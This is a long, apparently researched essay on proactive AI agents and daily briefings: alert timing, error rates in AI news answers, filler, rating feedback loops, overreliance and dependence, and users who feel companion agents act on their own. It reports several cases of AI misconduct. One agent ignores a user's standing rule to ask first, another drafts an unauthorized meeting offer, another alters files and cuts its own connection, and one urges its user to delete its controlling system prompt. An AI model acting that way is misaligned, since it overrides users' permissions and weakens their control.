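The warning fits the independent evidence. Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which came second in Pei and colleagues' test. The judges accepted 70% of the model's responses. They found 11% of all its responses premature, and in another 7% the model did nothing when it should have helped. Duet has its own instructions and safeguards, so its rates may differ.

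Even an agent that judges urgency correctly can alert its user too late if it checks infrequently. Duet's checks are hours apart to conserve the subscriber's usage allowance. If they fell at 10:30 and 1:30, Carol wouldn't hear about the concert hall's 10:40 email until after lunch. Users can set how often Duet messages them and about which topics. Carol could use these settings to limit trivial messages, but lowering the frequency may delay urgent ones too.

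### Help that waits until morning

Much of an agent's work can wait, and people seem to prefer that it does. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to react to written scenarios. In only 27% of responses did participants accept correct help that competed with work they were already doing. When the agent did the work overnight instead, they accepted it in 98% of responses, even though the result needed correcting the next day. In another scenario, immediate help would have taken ten minutes to review without getting in the way of anything, but 64% still preferred it to wait.

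The participants also cared about permission. In one scenario, a user of a language-class app had told the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. It asked once, then two days later added a session without asking. The session was correct and didn't clash with anything. Across the scenarios, trust fell by 1.9 points on a five-point scale when the agent switched from respecting such wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.3 when it switched back.

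These participants read about agents rather than using one, and all of them already knew the technology. They may have been more forgiving of overnight errors than they would be at seven in the morning with a client waiting. Even so, their preference for delay is strong. It favors briefings over interruptions, which also means that Carol relies more on the briefing.

### Factual errors in AI news answers

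The largest body of evidence about accuracy concerns public news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes a study with the BBC in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the BBC/EBU team.

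The results were poor:

- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had a significant problem with sources, such as crediting a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.
- 20% had a major problem with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*.
- 81% had some problem, if minor ones count, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

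Gemini raised the averages in the BBC/EBU report, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with below 25% for each of the other three products. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to a comparable 37% in the new study. Newer models have since replaced the ones the journalists tested, so 45% is a poor estimate of the error rate in late 2026.

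*Using AI to create a personalised daily briefing* (dantaylorwatt, 2026) describes a much smaller test that comes closer to a scheduled briefing. The blogger, who used to work at the BBC, asked ChatGPT for a daily round-up of AI and media news from the past 24 hours. The sample edition kept to the subject and linked to recent sources. The next morning's edition had three stories, one of them another outlet's account of a story from the day before. Gemini, given the same instructions, returned eight stories, none from the past 24 hours. This is one person's experience over two days, but a reader who doesn't already follow the subject could easily miss that a story was repeated or old.

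### From news to Carol's inbox

The news figures don't apply directly to a personal briefing. A news answer may combine several websites that disagree, while Carol's 10:00 appointment is a single entry in her calendar, so the agent can copy it and identify its source much more easily. Mrs Ortega's long complaint about a sticking key is harder, because the agent has to summarize it without adding a detail or changing the meaning. That task is closer to what the journalists tested.

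Personal briefings also have problems that the news study didn't cover. The broadcasters chose the questions, so the assistants never had to decide which of 120 items deserved attention. Anyone who knows better can notice a false claim about a public event, but only Carol has the emails behind her briefing. The agent's memory can also be a source of old information, for example if it still has Mrs Ortega's previous address.

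A briefing can often contain an error even when each item in it is unlikely to be wrong. If each of eleven items had a 5% chance of a significant error, independently of the others, 43% of briefings would contain at least one. Carol's agent would be right 95% of the time, but she would still get about two faulty briefings in a working week. Links to the original emails would let her check the items that matter most, though they wouldn't help with an email the agent had left out.

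### A slot to fill every morning

An agent can finish a heartbeat without messaging its user, but it is expected to send something for a 7 a.m. briefing. On a quiet day, nothing may pass the threshold for inclusion, so the agent has to either send an empty briefing or lower the threshold.

Fixing the number of items makes this worse. If Carol's briefing always has five items and only two matter today, the other three are filler. If nine matter tomorrow, it leaves out at least four. A fixed threshold for importance would keep the standard the same and let the length vary. The pressure to add filler is greatest when the subject is open, because almost anything can pass as "useful or interesting" and the agent can always find something like a tip about social media marketing.

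Telling an agent not to pad its briefing can help. The blogger gave ChatGPT this instruction, and it seems to have complied, sending only three stories on its first scheduled morning. Gemini's eight stale stories look like filler, but one test can't show whether it padded the list or failed to find anything recent.

The agent should send a briefing even when it has nothing important to report. Carol can read "43 new emails, none from clients" in two seconds and know that the agent ran and what it checked.

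### How ratings narrow the briefing

Ratings help the agent learn what Carol wants, to some extent. In tests reported in *ProAgent* (2025), a system that used a profile drawn from its users' feedback offered less unnecessary help. *ProAgent* also notes that people can disagree about what is unnecessary. While shopping, some users might welcome an unrequested price comparison that the person labeling the data had marked as a mistake.

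The trouble is that Carol can rate only what she sees. Suppose a briefing starts with equal numbers of items about soundboards and insurance. She likes 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Each week, the agent multiplies each topic's share by the rate at which she liked it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio between the topics grows by a factor of 1.5 a week:

| Weeks of ratings | Soundboards | Insurance |
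|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

After ten weeks, the briefing contains almost no insurance items, although Carol liked two in five of them and never asked for fewer. Once the agent stops showing a topic, it gets no new ratings that could bring the topic back. Real products may use formulas that cut topics less sharply, and how long a refusal lasts depends on how the agent stores it. But any system that learns only from the items it has shown can develop this blind spot.

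Ratings, like Carol's praise for clever marketing tips, favor what she enjoys over what she would miss. A developer could reserve one item a day for a topic with few ratings, or ask Carol a month later which items she had used. Carol could also exempt subjects herself, for instance by writing "always include insurance and tax deadlines, whatever I've rated" in her standing instructions.

### Pulse's closing message

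OpenAI designed ChatGPT Pulse to stop after a handful of cards and display the message "That's all for today". *ChatGPT Pulse Delivers Curated News and Insights to Help Professionals Stay Informed* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) contrasts this design with social media feeds that keep people scrolling. The design limited how much of the morning Pulse could take up, but Pulse still had to find several topics even on a dull day. A user might also have taken the message to mean that nothing else needed attention, when it meant only that there were no more cards.

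Meta's Muse has no such daily end. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* called it "sort of relentless". Some of its messages were plainly useful. It found an email he had missed and pointed out that a vacation left him little time before a deadline. Others reported things that he or Muse had done. Muse listed a Google security alert as worth a glance, while explaining that its own login had caused it, and later notified him about a password he had just changed. He ended up wanting to give it more access, so the extra messages evidently didn't bother him much.

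How often an agent writes depends partly on what its developer measures. The blogger had predicted that companies would compete to make personalized briefings a daily habit, and expects them to use the briefings to keep people from switching to a competitor. Pulse can serve that aim even though each day's briefing ends, since someone who finishes it in three minutes can still open it every morning. A company that counted opened messages would have a reason to send more. If its measure gives credit for each message users open and subtracts nothing for those they didn't want, then *C* in Horvitz's rule is zero. The threshold is then also zero, so the agent should send every message that has any chance of being opened. Companion apps can go further by treating the relationship itself as a reason to write.

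Carol can use her instructions to restore a reason for the agent to hold back messages. She could limit it to two unscheduled messages a day, not counting same-day changes to appointments. The agent would then have to decide whether a newsletter matters more than whatever else might come up before evening, but it could still tell her about a same-day change from the concert hall at 11:00.

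## How do users come to rely on the agent and stop checking it?

If an agent rarely writes to Carol and is almost always right, she has little reason to open her own calendar. Skipping this check saves her a few minutes every morning, and on most mornings it does no harm.

### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

How much Carol should check depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose an item in her briefing has a 2% chance of being wrong. If it is a new client's address, a mistake could waste an hour of driving, so she loses an average of 1.2 minutes by not checking. She should check, because opening the client's email takes only half a minute. If the item is the title of an article in the guild newsletter, a mistake would waste a minute at most, and checking isn't worth the trouble. Her reliance is warranted if she skips only the checks that would take more time than they save.

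Overreliance means skipping checks worth making. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse in *Humans and Automation* and include monitoring failures among its results. Dependence means being unable or unwilling to do without the agent, however accurate it is.

| | On an ordinary morning | When the agent is wrong or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted reliance | Carol opens the emails behind new addresses and same-day changes, and skips the rest | She checks more for a while after finding an error |
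| Overreliance | She checks nothing, even before a long drive | She follows the briefing to the wrong address, although the right one was in the email |
| Dependence | She may check carefully or not at all | In a week without the agent, she misses appointments or puts off work until it is back |

On a morning when the agent is running and makes no mistakes, an observer might not be able to tell which row Carol is in. Overreliance becomes visible only when the agent makes a mistake, and dependence only when it is switched off, so a study can't measure either if its agents are always available and happen to be right.

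### Why checking declines

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and concluded that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. At seven in the morning, Carol is loading her van and answering the phone. Unlike an unloaded van, the briefing looks finished even if she hasn't dealt with it, so she drops the checking first. On this account, she will probably check least on her busiest days, when a missed appointment may also be hardest to fit in later.

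The kind of mistake also matters. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) studies the first failure after a long run of correct performance. It distinguishes wrong advice, which it links to automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's recommendation), from missing advice, which it links to complacency. If the briefing lists Mr Hale at 11:00 instead of 10:00, Carol at least sees a time she could question, but if it leaves out the concert hall, she has to remember it herself.

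### One error every five days

Suppose the briefing lists ten items a day and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. Carol receives one wrong item every five days on average. If she checks one item a day, chosen at random, she finds about one mistake every fifty days, out of about ten that the agent makes in that time.

She would get the right error rate, 2%, if she divided the one mistake she found by the fifty items she checked. But she is more likely to remember one mistake in fifty briefings, which contain five hundred items, and that makes the rate seem like 0.2%.

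Counting this way can make her almost certain of something false. Suppose she starts out thinking that error rates of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely, and her first thirty checks turn up nothing. That would happen 55% of the time even at the higher rate, so it should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 63%. If she also counts the 270 items she never checked as correct, her confidence rises to 99.6%, although about six of the 300 items were wrong. She might then check just one item in twenty, and would find a mistake only every hundred days.

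Carol discovers some mistakes without checking the agent's work, for instance when she rings the bell at a client's old address. She may never discover that the agent summarized a complaint too mildly, so the mistakes she knows about are a poor sample of the ones it makes.

A fairly well-established way to keep people checking is to hand control back to them from time to time, which can prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. Carol could do this by writing her own list from her calendar and inbox every tenth morning, before she opens the briefing. She would still check ten items every ten days and find wrong ones as often as she does now. But she would also notice what the briefing had left out, which she can't do by checking only the items on it.

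### What a daily schedule adds

People choose to ask a chatbot a question, and many stay quite involved after that. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 as part of a pilot program for outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026). In over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, they set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted the result instead of using it word for word.

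Carol doesn't make that decision about her briefing, which arrives whether or not she has a question. The effort of asking seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants used an AI helper more when requests were less burdensome. A schedule removes the effort of making each request.

The briefing comes so regularly that reading it becomes a habit, and after a few months Carol may not remember what she used to do at seven. Because the agent handles so many tasks, she also loses the separate sources that could have contradicted it. When she kept a paper diary and read her own email, a client's message could alert her to a wrong entry in the diary. Now the same agent reads both. Carol can also come to trust the agent on one task because it has done well on another, though three hundred correct addresses are little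 evidence that it can judge which client is upset.

Two reviewers' accounts suggest that users can come to rely on an agent quickly. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reports using his agent more and more within days. It asked for access to each tool only when a task required it, and he found that these requests let him get comfortable with allowing more. TechRadar's reviewer wanted to give Muse more access even though he had caught it drafting a reply that offered a meeting he hadn't agreed to. Unlike most users, both men were reading closely because they had an article to write.

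### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The best field data on how oversight changes with experience come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%.

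Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops). Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users grant Claude more freedom without intervening much more often.

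The interruption rate is a weak measure of checking. When Claude sorted a large sample of interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which need more input. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so auto-approval may rise partly because those who never trusted it left.

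Users can be right to intervene less when an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the evidence for the improvement isn't independent.

A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but Carol can check a summary of Mrs Ortega's complaint only by reading the complaint. She also can't interrupt a briefing, because the agent finished it before she woke up. Some of the other agent activity in the study looks more like Carol's case. On a ten-point scale, Claude rated automated status checks during heartbeats at 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and monitoring email for urgent business messages at 7.5 and 1.7. These ratings apply to single actions, so a check that overlooked the concert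 hall's email would probably still count as low-risk.

### Signs of dependence in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for dependence more directly. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One of their scales covers reliance. At the mild level, a user checks in habitually or feels uncomfortable without the AI. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level, the user can't function and might write "I can't get through my day without you".

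According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, moderate signs in 1 in 450 to 500, and mild signs in about 1 in 150. Some people in the severe group asked whether to shower or eat first and worried about running out of messages. Roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

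These are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people depend on Claude. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, whereas dependence on a daily agent would build up over months. Above all, the method relies on what people write, so if Carol gradually stopped opening her calendar and never mentioned it, all her conversations would score "none".

The study also rated conversations for their potential to disempower users, meaning to leave them with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where there were signs that someone had acted on the AI's words against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But people who had come to believe something false kept approving.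 Carol's satisfaction at breakfast is therefore poor evidence that she is right to rely on the agent, because she judges the briefing before she can know what it left out.

### Reminders and unaided memory

Unlike a summary, Carol's Friday reminder to invoice Mr Hale stores a plan outside her head and brings it up at the right time. Psychologists call this intention offloading, and people also do it with diary entries and notes on the fridge.

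Reminders could affect her own memory in two ways. She may never memorize the invoice because she expects a reminder, and if the reminder fails, she forgets that invoice. Anyone who uses a diary accepts this risk. More seriously, years of reminders could make her worse at remembering new plans, including those she never gave the agent.

An experiment has to distinguish relying on reminders from losing the ability to remember without them. People will do badly if researchers secretly remove a reminder they were counting on, even if their memory hasn't got worse. To test ability, the researchers would have to announce that no reminders are coming, hand out new errands, and compare the results with those of people who never had reminders. Recent studies of skill after AI assistance come close to this design, because participants work on new problems after the AI is taken away. But these studies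 test arithmetic, reading, puzzles or programming, and getting worse at those doesn't necessarily mean getting worse at remembering errands.

### Skill after the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked on twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then on three more after the researchers removed it without warning. They got 57% of the last three right, compared with 74% for people who worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

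Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the standardized effect (the difference divided by the typical spread of scores) fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

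How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it:

| Second experiment | Correct without AI at the end |
|---|---|
| Mostly took direct answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% |
| Said they didn't use the AI (12%) | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

However, people sorted themselves into these groups. Those who ignored the available answers were probably keener to do the problems, and three easy questions at the start may not have measured that difference. Motivation is also a problem for the study as a whole, because pay didn't depend on correct answers. Someone who had just received eleven solutions might have stopped trying on the twelfth problem without having lost any ability. The session took about fifteen minutes, so the results don't show what a year of help would do. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting them broadly.

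Other experiments disagree about whether using AI helps or harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without an assistant, and those who had used one beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of the gain remained a week later. In both studies, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than people who had it produce the work, but again, the participants had chosen how to use it.

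The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The elite group may use AI in a way that helps them learn, or the competitions may have filtered out people whose learning AI harmed.

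All of these people were still learning, but Carol already knows how to run her week, so a study of experienced doctors is closer to her position. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies by 19 experienced specialists in Poland, before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. But the study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season may have contributed to the drop. With only three months of data on each side, the researchers also couldn't tell a temporary dip from a lasting loss.

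A briefing gives Carol a finished list, so it is closer to a direct answer than to a hint. If it weakens anything, it will probably weaken her sense of which clients are getting impatient and how full next week is, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### The case for leaning on an agent

Carol may reply that she never wanted to be good at reading email, and that spending less time on it gives her more time to work on pianos. Sharma and colleagues accept this kind of argument. In their example, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

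People have also long relied on human assistants. Muse reminded TechRadar's reviewer of a former assistant who was always more on top of his schedule than he was. For someone with attention difficulties or a failing memory, the right comparison is with the appointments they would miss on their own. They may always need the agent, as many people always need glasses.

A user who depends on an agent can still be better off with it. Suppose Carol forgets one appointment every four weeks without an agent, or 13 a year. With it, she forgets one every 26 weeks, but in any week when the agent is down she forgets three, because she has lost the habit of checking her calendar. If the agent is down for one week a year, she forgets about five appointments instead of 13. It would have to be down for nearly four weeks a year before she was worse off. These numbers are invented, and with real ones she could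 be worse off, especially if the appointments she forgot while the agent was down were important.

Comparing the agent to a calendar is less convincing, because a calendar shows Carol everything she put into it and lets her choose, while an agent selects for her and can leave something out. A secretary who left something out would at least hear about it from an angry client.

To test whether agents help or harm their users, researchers could give half of a group of volunteers an agent for six months and the other half an ordinary calendar with reminders, then count every missed appointment and late invoice in both groups. With the volunteers' prior consent, they could also plant a few harmless errors in the agent's work and switch it off for one unannounced week. Fewer misses overall would count in the agent's favor. The number of easily caught planted errors that people missed would measure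 overreliance. If the agent group did worse than the calendar group during the week off and was still worse a month later, that would suggest people had lost some ability and had not just been caught off guard. People with memory or attention difficulties should form a separate group, since the balance of help and harm may be quite different for them.

### What developers have said about reliance

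In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. It wants Claude not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This standard would allow Carol to hand over her inbox, but it would count against an agent that kept doing her accounts after she had said she wanted to learn bookkeeping.

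In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on keeping users connected to the wider world. It discourages behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This mainly protects lonely users. Carol has no particular feelings about her agent, but she could still go a year without checking it.

Whether she would endorse her reliance if she reflected on it is a better test in her case, but she needs an occasion to reflect. A model in a conversation can ask whether she wants an answer or an explanation, but one that writes her briefing at seven has no chance to ask unless its developer adds one, such as a monthly question about which items she has checked.

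Training doesn't reliably enforce the principle either. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers to test a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did little to change how often disempowering ones appeared. That is better than rewarding them, but a company that objects to unhealthy reliance would presumably want its training to discourage it.

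### Fourteen days' notice

Even a user who is right to rely on an agent depends on the supplier to keep it running. When OpenAI retired ChatGPT Pulse in June 2026, it gave the remaining users 14 days' notice. Their saved cards and undeleted chats stayed available as ordinary chats. Scheduled tasks start only when a user requests them, so someone who ignored the app during a two-week vacation could have returned to find that their briefings had stopped.

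Pulse had also kept a history of each user's feedback, including the topics they requested for the next day. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention carrying that history over to scheduled tasks. Someone who had spent months teaching Pulse to leave out sports might have had to start again.

American employees also customarily give two weeks' notice, but a departing secretary can tell a successor that Mrs Ortega prefers a phone call. If that fact is stored only in Carol's agent, she could lose it when the product closes. She can protect herself by keeping her appointments in a calendar that works without the agent, along with her own copy of her standing instructions and a page of notes on her clients. She could also switch the agent off for a quiet week in February, when forgetting something would do the least harm, to see which tasks she forgets without it.

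## Why do some users feel that the agent has a life of its own?

Carol could switch off her agent for a quiet week and worry only about forgetting things. Other people see similar agents as friends or partners, and some want them to have interests of their own. The second half of Feng and colleagues' paper reports interviews with ten users who had built or modified companions like these, using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

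All ten participants were women, aged 19 to 37. Nine called the agent a romantic partner, and one called it a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted between three months and two years. Seven had agents that ran on a timer, and seven had agents that kept records about themselves, such as diaries or lists of wishes. Six participants had no programming experience when they started.

The researchers recruited participants through public posts on one social media platform and didn't verify their descriptions of their systems. People who built a companion but never felt it had a life of its own had little reason to post about it. The interviews can help explain the impression, but they don't show how common it is, especially among people whose agent only manages their calendar.

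### The search for a school

One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. She didn't ask her agent to act on this, but after a scheduled wake-up it searched the school's website. She took this as an attempt to find out what had drawn her to the school, and it moved her.

The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the search would change her feelings. She said no. She said the waking was programmed, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment."

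Her reasoning has four steps:

1. She set the timer and connected the search tool, so she caused the agent to run.
2. She never told it to look up the school.
3. The agent therefore chose the school.
4. It chose the school because it wanted to understand something that mattered to her.

The first three steps hold up if her account is accurate. The fact that a timer woke the agent doesn't mean that it can't choose anything, since people woken by an alarm clock still decide how to spend the morning. Her timer left many searches possible, and the model's output determined which one took place.

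The fourth step doesn't follow, because the subject could have come from the model's habits, recent notes or a guess about the user, as with other open instructions. The agent's information about the school could only have come from its stored text, and a companion's notes are probably full of details about its user. A model trained to give answers people like may also tend to pick subjects that will please them. Each of these explanations would account for the search without the agent having a wish.

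Coincidence could also explain some of the effect. Suppose an agent runs four times a day for five months, or about 600 times, and in one run out of ten it looks up a random detail from its notes about the user. If one detail in twelve matters deeply to her, about five of the 60 searches will involve such a detail. She will probably remember those five much better than searches about trivial details, such as her brand of shampoo.

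Running the agent twenty times from the same starting point, as in the swap test, would show how much the notes had determined its choice. If it looked up the school in eighteen runs, the choice was nearly fixed before "that moment", but if it did so only once, chance played a large part. A second test could plant two equally short remarks in the notes, one about a painful regret and one about a shoe shop that had closed. If the agent kept returning to the regret, that would show it can pick out what matters to its user.

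That would be a real and useful ability, and it might be fair to call it attentiveness. But a system that was merely good at predicting what moves people would also pass, so the test couldn't show whether the agent cares or feels anything.

An agent's claims about how it spent its time are easier to check. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that research on companions usually measures the relationship from the user's side and doesn't examine whether anything in the system backs the agent's claims. If an agent says it spent the afternoon reading about a school, its log should contain the searches. In the companion pulse, the program saves a note after every heartbeat, even if the model chose to rest, and later heartbeats receive these notes, so the agent can come to describe an afternoon in which nothing happened as something it did. The add-on dylan-heartbeat also writes diary entries,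 but Feng and colleagues found no code that feeds them back to the model. A user who reads the diary might think the entries are memories that influence the agent, but they apparently have no effect on what it says next.

### Why understanding the mechanism didn't remove the impression

P1 had set up a monitor that passed observations about her to the model. She said she knew that AI has no consciousness, yet "it feels more like a being with a soul and consciousness." P2, who could program, wanted her agent to have an independent personality and accepted that the personality might be simulated.

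Users who had built their own agents understood the timers, memory files and tools. They knew why the model ran and what it could read, but not what it would write, so the result could still surprise them. Feng and colleagues argue that the sense of autonomy arises exactly where the configuration leaves a decision to the model.

This feeling is related to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means making sense of a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The stance is often practical. Carol can predict her agent quite well by assuming that it "wants" to avoid double bookings, but she couldn't predict it by thinking about the billions of numbers inside the model. However, the success of such predictions isn't evidence of what the agent experiences.

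The search also meant something to P10 because of what she had told the agent before, and explaining the timer doesn't change that. In the same way, a letter is no less moving to someone who knows how the post works. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody doubts that a letter has a writer, whereas people can doubt that there is anyone behind the agent's search.

There is little direct evidence on whether an agent seems more alive just because it takes the initiative. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared a robot that offered help with one that waited for requests while people solved puzzles. Among the 14 participants who had no experience with language models, the five who worked with the proactive robot rated it as more humanlike than the others rated theirs, 2.8 against 2.1. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition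 in proactive conversational agents* (2026), users mostly reported calm, attention or happiness while talking to an agent that took the initiative. Neither result shows how people react when an agent messages them at work and they haven't thought about it all day.

### Giving the agent more room

The impression affected what participants built. P9 had come to see her agent as a partner whose wishes deserved respect, so she made a file where it could record them, including ones it couldn't fulfill. The agent rarely went back to the file. P10 worked hard to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals. Forwarding the letters herself would have been easier, but she wanted her agent to have correspondence that she didn't read. It used the tool only a few times, but she didn't regret the work.

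P3 deleted much of her system prompt at what she called her agent's "strong suggestion", after it told her the prompt was too controlling. Before that, she had seen how other users ran their companions and had discussed autonomy with her own agent. A model is more likely to generate a request for autonomy when its context already includes discussion of it, so the request that P3 took as the agent's own view may have come partly from her.

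Even so, participants kept control over some things. P6's agent had to ask before it paid for takeout. P9 let her agent write freely, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the text. P10 refused to give her agent a camera, even one that stored images only on her own equipment, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of her partner. She might have considered a camera pointed somewhere else if the agent had strongly requested it.

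Feng and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't have to read everything an agent writes, but that two kinds of material should always be open to inspection and correction: the agent's records about the user, and anything that reaches beyond the relationship between them, such as posts, purchases and messages to other people. P10's pen pals, for example, received letters from an agent whose owner had chosen not to look.

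### When the companion breaks down

Some participants felt hurt by their agent's faults even when they knew the cause. P6 was upset when her agent forgot or misunderstood her, although she recognized that this was an engineering problem. She told the agent she was hurt and then discussed design changes with it. P1 reacted more like a system administrator. After her agent altered files on her computer and cut off its own messaging connection, she restricted it to read-only access.

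Other relationships faded. P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tools, and after many attempts to fix it she lost patience and spent more time with a different model. P2 had kept her companion's memories, but its personality also depended on a model that she didn't control. She suspected that the company had changed that model, because the companion no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself in the familiar way. She tried fixing the code and lowering her expectations, then put the system aside for a while.

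### Comfort, loneliness and dependence

People get comfort from AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to one, apparently because they felt heard. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey in Japan that linked companion use with greater well-being, most strongly among lonely people. P10's pleasure at the search was also real, whatever caused it, and nothing in her account suggests that it harmed her.

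The effects of longer use are harder to judge. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that sustained use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is a correlation, so loneliness or another problem could be causing both the sustained use and the lower well-being.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a randomized trial at MIT and OpenAI that is especially relevant to work assistants because it used ordinary ChatGPT. They asked 981 people to chat for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

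On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may have chatted more.

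Comparisons between the assigned groups are somewhat more reliable. For the same amount of daily use, voice users were less dependent than text users. People given personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics. Even these results are uncertain, because voice users chatted longer (5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text) and the analysis adjusts for usage time, which the voice itself had affected.

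*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that attachment isn't only a risk of personal conversation. As daily use rose, dependence rose more steeply among participants given non-personal topics than among those who chose freely. Dependence was low overall, though, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants received $100 for completing the study, so the trial can't show who would have stopped without the money. They also started the daily conversations themselves, so the trial is a poor guide to agents that message users first.

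The agent's manner seems to matter as well. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI that sought a relationship with AI that avoided one. Of all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency. This pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked to the relationship-seeking AI, and about nine points more common when the conversations were also emotional. A developer could give an agent that works on a schedule the same manner, so this risk isn't confined to products sold as companions.

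Still, people seem to feel much closer to companions than to assistants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Carol is probably more like the ChatGPT users, although a daily agent that knows her clients may come to feel closer than a website she visits when she has a question. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that dependence can grow out of routine use, and reports substantial changes in people's preferences after conversations with an AI that nobody had set up to give emotional support.

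### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

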